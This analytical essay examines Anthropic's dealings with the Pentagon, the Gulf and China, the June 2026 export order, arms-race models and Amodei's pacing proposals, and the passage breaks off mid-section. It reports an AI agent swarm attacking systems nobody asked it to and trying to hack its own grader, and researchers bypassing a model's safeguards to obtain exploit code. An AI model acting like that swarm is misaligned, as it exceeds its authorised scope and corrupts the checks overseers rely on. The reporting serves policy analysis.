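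- **Washington.** On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users more than once, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, which is not punishment for speech.

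The courts reached different conclusions from similar facts. Lin found that one set of refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the limits on the Pentagon existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

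On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

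### Work for intelligence agencies

The ban has not ended Anthropic's national-security business. In April 2026 Axios reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says the Financial Times later reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, which was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations". Two people familiar with the arrangement told the Financial Times that the model would help break into networks in countries like China or Iran. Security Affairs' *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* adds that the work relies on an explicit exception to the ban. It also says it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations or only set up the software.

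Anthropic publishes reports on Chinese hackers who use Claude, and it is reportedly helping an American agency use a stronger Claude model against China. A company that does such work for the government benefits when Washington sees China as a threat. But Amodei openly proposed in 2024 that democracies use AI for military advantage, and someone who sincerely believed in that entente strategy would take the same work.

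It is also hard to tell how much the work earns. Fortune wrote in July that Anthropic "still relies heavily on federal contracts", but the one large contract with a published value was tiny compared with its total revenue. Classified work and sales through contractors could add a lot. Anthropic evidently expects the market to grow, since it has hired Teresa Carlson as head of global public sector and put its Fable 5.1 model on its government platform, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

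### Gulf investment

Amodei's position on Gulf state investment is the hardest to reconcile with his writing about autocracies. In July 2025 Wired published a leaked memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money.

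Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, which Anthropic announced two days before it barred customers under Chinese control. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, joined another round in February 2026.

Amodei distinguished between taking an autocracy's money and giving it control of AI. He still opposed building very large data centres in the Gulf because a government could seize the chips, whereas a minority shareholder cannot operate Claude. The distinction is reasonable, but he applied it where Anthropic needed the money. A Chinese-owned games studio in Dublin cannot buy a subscription, though it has less influence over Anthropic than a large shareholder.

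The memo is good evidence that commercial need can override Amodei's dislike of enriching autocrats, but it isn't evidence that investors control what Anthropic says about them. In September 2026, seven months after MGX invested, the company publicly linked Emirati officials to a covert campaign against UN investigators.

### The export order of June 2026

For most of June 2026, Anthropic was the target of the kind of national-security control it had sought for others.

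| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs an executive order that sets up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for cyber defence |
| June 12 | The government orders Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
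| June 26 | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the order the first export control to target specific AI models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

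The government acted because of a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, the government had cut off foreigners, including allies, from a capability a Chinese model already had.

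A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the security concerns had damaged trust and led to the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Outsiders therefore know about the technical dispute mainly from Anthropic's account.

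Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models, warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a common industry standard.

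In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the procedure but repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It was therefore not contradicting itself. But in March 2025 it had asked for export controls on some model weights, and the system it wanted to extend gives officials wide discretion, which Anthropic itself faced in June 2026. Foreign companies that meet a presumption of denial on chips don't get a transparent process either.

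The order is evidence against the theory that Anthropic has captured its regulators, since a company with that much influence would be unlikely to lose its newest product three days after launch. The settlement gives the theory more support. Anthropic is now drafting a framework for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and wants the eventual rules to apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules could still affect developers very differently. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 after release, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do the same. Many start-ups also could not afford round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports, which Anthropic is setting up.

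The draft would give small developers some protection. It rates a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do, so a flaw in a weak model would score low. OpenAI, which had to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month, also wants a fixed review process, Axios reported. The two companies may want predictability, as any business would, but they would also have more say over the rules than developers who aren't involved in the discussions.

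### What conduct can show about motive

A sacrifice is good evidence of conviction when the company expected the loss and had no obvious way to recover it. The Pentagon refusal meets that test, but the lost Chinese revenue barely does. In the case of the Gulf investment, Anthropic stopped putting its principles ahead of money when it thought its place at the frontier was at risk. Conviction and profit were both reasons to take that investment, because Amodei believes that a careful company has to be at the frontier to do any good.

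Amodei proposed the entente in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models look like serious competitors, so the position probably did not come from fear of losing customers to them. Distillation and open-weight models became prominent in Anthropic's arguments only in 2026, when they also threatened its sales. Commercial interest may have influenced which dangers Anthropic emphasised, even if it did not create the underlying belief.

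Anthropic's motive matters most for the claims that only Anthropic can check, namely its attributions of hacking and its distillation totals. Outside researchers have measured China's chip output and the lag of its models, so those findings would hold even if Anthropic's only motive were money.

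## Whether the framing feeds an arms race

Anthropic could be sincere about China and still do harm by saying so. Its critics fear that talk of staying ahead of China helps to create the contest it describes. That fear contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The framing makes American companies and officials hurry, at the expense of safety.
2. It makes China hurry too, or even strike before the United States gets too far ahead.
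3. It makes cooperation on AI's dangers harder.

In 2017, Amodei warned that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The technology analyst Paul Triolo recalls this warning in his Cairo Review article *A Costly Illusion of Control* and contrasts it with Amodei's later support for winning the race.

Words and policies may also have different effects. Mowshowitz, for example, supports the chip controls but thinks the hostile tone makes good outcomes less likely.

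### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, even if neither wants a fight. Washington might restrict chip exports to China because it fears a Chinese army with powerful AI. Beijing cannot be sure that the United States would use its lead only for defence, so it might see the restrictions as an attempt to hold China down. It might then build its own chips and restrict exports of minerals that American factories need. Washington could take this as proof of hostility and tighten its controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes this "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China might seek leverage in the Taiwan Strait.

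The critic who found Amodei's view of international relations simplistic also complained that his January 2026 essay never discussed this problem. The critic distinguished autocratic governments, which repress their own people, from aggressive ones, which threaten other countries. Amodei's case for an American lead requires China to be dangerous abroad as well as repressive at home. He argues that powerful AI would give an autocracy the means to dominate others, but that argument doesn't address China's intentions.

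AI may make the dilemma worse than earlier weapons did. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that states can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities. Two governments could therefore each believe they would win a war. Sudden AI progress could also make one side fear that it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent and act rashly in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken.

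Rendall and colleagues still see reasons to doubt that either country would attack to stop the other's AI programme. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes many of the world's advanced chips.

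In his essays, Amodei tries to remove the first of these restraints by persuading policymakers that powerful AI is near and will decide the balance of power. If Chinese leaders came to believe this too, a large American lead could look to them like a "closing window", as Bauschard puts it. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Beijing might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. This is plausible, but neither writer offers evidence that Chinese leaders are thinking this way.

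### Would China race anyway?

Whether rhetoric matters depends partly on what each country would gain by holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes supporters of racing as assuming a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The table ranks the four outcomes for one country, first under that assumption and then for a country that fears the race itself more.

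| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Greater fear of the race |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | Best | Second |
| Both hold back | Second | Best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| It holds back and its rival races | Worst | Worst |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get their third choice, although both would prefer that neither raced. Speeches make little difference, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does. With the rankings in the last column, a country should race only if it expects its rival to race. American talk of winning could then lead China to race, because Chinese leaders would take it as a sign that the United States plans to.

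Amodei's view resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because he expects authoritarian countries to continue even if democracies stop. If he is right, an American company's silence would not stop China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that supporters of racing overestimate the gains and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Tegmark is more hopeful, because he expects each country to restrain its own companies out of self-interest.

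### How a close race reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to be the first to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability score and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so they are subtracted from its capability score. The team with the highest result wins. If the winner chose precautions of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster.

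The model also includes hostility between teams, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 2.0, its rival has 1.2, and hostility is 1. The rival can score 1.2 by dropping all its precautions, so the leader can take precautions of 0.8 and still match it. If the rival's capability rises to 1.8, the leader can take precautions of only 0.2 and still match it.

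| Lead | Hostility | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20 percent |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60 percent |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 percent |

Hostility matters because a rival that would gain something from the leader's success has less reason to take risks. At a hostility of 0.5, the leader can double its precautions without tempting the rival to drop its own.

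Anthropic relies on the same logic when it argues that companies with Chinese rivals close behind will rush releases and skimp on testing. In the model, a longer lead makes the leader safer, but less hostility helps just as much. A policy that doubled both the lead and the hostility would leave the risk unchanged. Supporters of chip controls emphasise the lead, and critics of the framing emphasise the hostility. Nobody has measured either on the model's scale, so the model cannot show which effect is larger.

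In the model, the gap that matters is between the top two teams. Amodei said in early 2025 that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Chip controls do not lengthen one American company's lead over another. Adding teams also raises the model's average risk of disaster, from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five, when capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and hostility is 1.

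An experiment with people supports part of this account. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to a player's own risk, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind could produce unsafe behaviour, so a player's appetite for risk did not fully explain it. However, the players bore the risk themselves, whereas a careless AI developer would impose much of it on other people. The experiment also did not test whether a speech about a rival has the same effect as actually falling behind.

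Economic modelling also complicates the reply that controls make a race safer by slowing it. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a study of competing AI firms in which limiting computing power did not always improve safety. With few competitors, giving firms more resources sometimes improved safety, because they could use them for safety work as well as faster progress. The study concerns firms, and the effect on a Chinese laboratory short of chips might differ, but the finding gives some theoretical support to the Chinese complaint that chip controls leave laboratories less computing power for testing.

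### Who promoted the race story in Washington

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors studied the AI race narrative in a 2026 paper. One of the four drew on it for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which compares companies' adverts, testimony and policy submissions since 2017 with contracts, donations and government appointments from the same years.

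In the article's account, American alarm began in 2017, when China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon found uses for it:

- **Funding.** In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
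- **Defence contracts.** Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts.
- **Opposition to regulation.** Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used China to oppose SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing.
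- **A whole policy agenda.** In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission for Trump's AI Action Plan. It invoked the rivalry for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also found that major AI companies' submissions for the plan had thoroughly adopted the language of national security, and it quoted Google as well as OpenAI.

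Transformer calls Amodei "a key player" in promoting the more specific idea that the first country to reach AGI could gain lasting dominance. It connects this idea to the Biden administration's chip controls and to a network of officials, researchers and funders. WIRED linked the controls to the work of officials including Tarun Chhabra, now Anthropic's head of national security. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded some of the think tanks involved. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

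This is good evidence that companies used the race story and often benefited from it, but weaker evidence that the story changed what officials did. Administrations that agreed about the race drew opposite conclusions from it. Biden's officials restricted chips, while Sacks, Trump's adviser, wanted the world, including China, to run on American technology.

Anthropic also used the framing differently from most of the industry, since it wanted chip controls and supported some regulation at home. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a September 2025 event where Amodei argued that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should come before regulating AI. Both men argued from the danger of China leading in AI, but Cruz used it to oppose the kind of rules Amodei wanted.

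Trump did much the same a year later. On September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower AI development and tighter restrictions on China. The next day Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This is the clearest sign that talk of a race can defeat Anthropic's calls for caution, though Trump did not need Anthropic's influence to talk about winning.

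Zuckerberg and Altman were making similar arguments years before Anthropic existed. American companies also compete with one another for customers, staff and investment, and would hurry even without a Chinese rival. Anthropic has most likely contributed by making the argument more respectable, because it is known for worrying about safety. The documents in these studies cannot show how much that mattered.

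### What China did before and after the controls

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the rivalry predates its rhetoric. China's 2017 AI plan came five years before the first controls on AI chips, and Beijing had begun its drive for self-sufficiency in chips even earlier. However, *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI*, a study of Chinese strategic discussions, found that American progress was already causing anxiety and speeding up China's plans. The discussions were mostly about catching up with the United States, not overtaking it. On this evidence, Chinese strategists were reacting to what American AI could do, whether or not Americans talked about winning.

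A country can plan to lead in AI without planning to build AGI first. According to the 2026 study, China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI applications through the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. The government's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool rather than a decisive weapon.

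There is also evidence on the other side, though it is thinner. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In its new Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording but still an official commitment.

Spending and organisation are harder to disguise than language. When Transformer compared the two companies, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Beijing had made no concerted effort to combine the country's scattered computing power in one programme, as a state-led race to AGI would probably require. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think AI will first need to act in the physical world.

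Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This undercuts both the claim that American rhetoric has already started such a race and a simple version of Anthropic's argument, that the United States must hurry because Beijing is racing too. Chinese companies could still build dangerous AI without a national programme, and a shortage of chips could make the government look less ambitious than it is.

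Beijing has responded more clearly to the controls. By May 2025 it had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which Triolo describes as retaliation. The restrictions threatened to interrupt production at electric car makers and other companies. Triolo also sees Huawei's effort to rebuild the chip supply chain as part of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which talk of an arms race helps to produce one. Washington's earlier actions against Huawei would have given it reasons to make its own chips anyway, but the controls gave it a protected market.

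Supporters of the controls reply that a rival with fewer chips moves more slowly even if it tries harder. The gap in computing power supports this better than the gap in models, which has not clearly grown.

### How China received Amodei's essays

Chinese responses show how the framing is received in China. In June 2026 Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University, writing in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, interpreted Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* as an attempt to impress investors before a share sale and to repair relations with Trump. They noted that Amodei wanted to ban only the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, which would leave people in other countries unprotected. They also argued that Anthropic's attempt to align itself with American strategy had not protected it, since Washington restricted its newest models a day after the essay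 appeared.

The September essay drew a wider reaction. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and that the measures he proposed could widen America's lead over the next three to five years. He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require Chinese cooperation. Asked about the essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

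People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which republished a Global Times report, carries comments from three Chinese experts:

- Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, saw a contradiction between asking for China's cooperation and trying to widen the lead over it.
- Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that describing AI as decisive for national security raises an AI company's valuation and political importance.
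- Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models.

A state newspaper chose which experts to interview, so their comments show which arguments Beijing was happy to print, but not what its leaders were planning. The experts mostly doubted Amodei's motives. This is poor evidence that he frightened China into racing, because people who regard a warning as marketing have less reason to act on it. It fits the claim about cooperation better, since a government that doubts a speaker's good faith will also doubt his proposals.

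Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute questioned how this would work in comments to the Associated Press. If the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it the best chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei argues that China would have more reason to negotiate if it were behind. That may be true of a trade deal, but an AI safety agreement would require China to open its laboratories to a rival whose stated aim was to widen its lead.

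### Effects on cooperation

Some evidence comes from people who work on cooperation. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, whose opening line describes a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. According to Transformer, conservatives in Washington in 2026 accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he discussed cooperation on a panel with two Chinese scientists.

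Triolo saw a similar pattern in formal diplomacy. Britain started an international process on AI safety in 2023, which led to a network of government testing institutes. In February 2025 Triolo attended a closed meeting in Paris where China introduced its own safety body. He feared that Washington's focus on containing China would derail the process just as China was joining it.

Some of the obstacles come from China. Beijing has advised its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. This may be a response to American pressure or an ordinary precaution by a secretive government. The two governments later discussed AI despite the hostile language, so the framing has not made talks impossible, though it could have narrowed what they were willing to discuss.

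The best-documented examples involve the White House, senators' critics and the chip controls, not Anthropic's essays. Anthropic shares responsibility for the controls only to the extent that its lobbying helped bring them about.

### Separating cause from coincidence

American alarm, American controls and Chinese investment all grew in the same years, as did AI itself. Any of them could have driven the others, and rapid AI progress could explain all three. The following evidence would help to tell them apart:

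| Claim | Evidence that the framing is a cause | Evidence that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| American companies hurry | Internal records show a company cutting tests or advancing a release because of a Chinese rival | Companies make the same cuts in response to American rivals |
| American officials hurry | Officials drop a safety rule they had supported after hearing about China | They already opposed the rule, and cite China afterwards |
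| China hurries | Beijing centralises computing power or funds AGI soon after American statements, and its documents cite them | The changes follow new AI capabilities or older plans |
| Cooperation fails | Meetings collapse or agendas shrink after hostile statements | Talks stall over Taiwan, tariffs or inspections |

The China claim has already had one partial test. When Washington relaxed its controls on the H20 and then the H200, it kept talking about dominance, and Beijing still discouraged purchases. That suggests that easing the controls alone would not end the rivalry. It does not rule out that the controls drove it, because Chinese officials had already seen Washington halt H20 sales once and had good reason to expect another reversal. Testing the effect of the rhetoric would require keeping the controls while dropping the language of victory, which no American administration has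 tried since 2022.

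## Slowing AI development while keeping a lead over China

Amodei spent two years arguing that democracies had to get ahead in AI. Since September 2026 he has also argued that they should slow down, but by no more than their lead over China allows. Under that rule, the size of the lead determines how much extra time developers have to make AI safe.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In July 2026 Amodei joined more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies in asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). He set out his own plan on September 12.

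In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

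Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to show researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models show these problems, so researchers could put extra time to use. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Pacing, as he defines it, lets companies keep training models but requires them to take enough time to make each one safe. He proposed three steps:

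1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
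3. **Coordination with China.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

In the third step, Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" for chips, as he wrote that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

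### How much time a lead buys

Amodei's September essay says American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow by more, he warns, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

Amodei had raised the idea before the essay. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety, though he admitted the plan might be futile.

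If American models are three months ahead and American developers drop to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead disappears in six months. In that time, American developers make three months' worth of progress and Chinese developers make six.

| American pace | A three-month lead lasts | A twelve-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 3 months | 12 months |
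| Half speed | 6 months | 24 months |
| 80 percent of full speed | 15 months | 60 months |

In every row, the total delay is three months for the shorter lead and twelve months for the longer one. Slowing more gradually spreads the delay out but does not add to it. A three-month lead therefore gives developers a quarter of the extra year that Amodei hoped for, and they would have to use up the whole lead to get it.

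Recent estimates of the lead over China depend on the measure used, ranging from about three months on general ability to about eight months on tests that include private ones. Amodei's limit also applies to models that Chinese laboratories keep secret, which nobody outside China can measure.

A lead can also shrink suddenly. In written answers to a committee of the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic said its tests showed that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. If American developers had committed to a year's delay because they had an 18-month lead, they would have ended up six months behind.

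### Why pacing depends on chips and distillation

Amodei's September essay therefore combined the slowdown with familiar requests to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and distillation. He also wanted better security at AI companies. Slowing Chinese developers would let American ones slow down for longer without losing their lead.

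If such measures cut Chinese progress to 80 percent of its normal pace while American developers worked at half speed, a three-month lead would last ten months instead of six. That would delay American development by five months instead of three. With a twelve-month lead, the delay would be 20 months instead of 12. If the measures cut Chinese progress to half speed, American developers could work at half speed indefinitely without losing their lead.

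The record gives less reason to be confident that controls work this well. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening its controls. The gap might have closed faster without them, but these estimates don't show the widening that Amodei's plan needs.

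*America First*, an essay published on Substack, points out a tension between the common claims that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down and that Chinese companies progress by copying American models through distillation. If the second claim is largely true, an American slowdown would slow China too, and Washington might not need a treaty.

Suppose half of Chinese progress comes from American models. When American developers drop to half speed, Chinese progress falls to three-quarters of its normal pace. A three-month lead then lasts a year and allows six months of delay, twice as much as if Chinese developers were independent. The essay calls the argument speculation and suggests that researchers measure how much of each Chinese release derives from American models. No one has done so, and there is considerable evidence that Chinese laboratories can make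 progress without copying.

In the same example, stopping distillation completely would hold Chinese developers to half speed no matter what American developers did, so the lead would stop shrinking. Amodei's requests are consistent with his plan on this point. But if copying accounts for little of China's progress, neither the crackdown nor the slowdown would have much effect on Chinese laboratories.

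In Part 2, Amodei backed the three chip bills now in the defence package. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei's further argument that America had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time Part 2 appeared on November 30. Amodei then announced three further steps. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei proposed that Congress require every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

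The AI Futures Project responded with a forecast the next day. The table shows median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
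| 60-to-90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay, and describes the other estimates as medians of very wide ranges. The last row also assumes, generously, that the law would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to an AI model.

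Anthropic's own steps therefore use up almost none of the American lead, but the proposed law might use up all of it. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months to the second milestone would fit easily within a twelve-month lead. If the lead is only three months, Amodei's proposal would seem to exceed his own limit. The comparison is rough because Chinese developers have fewer chips and would probably take longer to automate their research.

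Anthropic wrote in a report earlier in 2026, summarised by Fudan University, that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics think the plan gives China too much. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the online magazine UnHerd, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win at AI either by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Amodei's inspections and release tests suit companies that can withdraw a model, but developers of open-weight models cannot do that. Leavy fears that such rules would hold back American open models when Alibaba's Qwen has already been downloaded three billion times in six months.

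That is a fair objection to the release rules. The complaint about superintelligence is weaker, because Amodei's limit is meant to keep China from getting there first. The limit would fail only if Americans overestimated their lead, which is a real possibility because estimates differ widely.

Lifland objects from the opposite direction. Amodei believes the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", and Lifland reads the essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could achieve this. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks that small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if Beijing proved determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without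 losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's rule, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to try first.

A pacing agreement also needs China's consent, and Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to get an agreement that restrains both countries.

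A threat works as a bargaining tool only if the other side can avoid it by agreeing. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while he seeks China's cooperation, so Beijing would face the same restrictions whether or not it slowed down. He would have to be willing to trade away at least some of the controls to use them as Goldstein and Salib propose.

### Checking that the other side has slowed down

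Even two governments willing to slow AI development would need a way to catch cheating. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, the industry has not agreed whether "paced" development should mean limits on what models can do, on the computing power companies use for research, or on how they divide their resources between old and new models. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

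The options differ in what an inspector would need to see:

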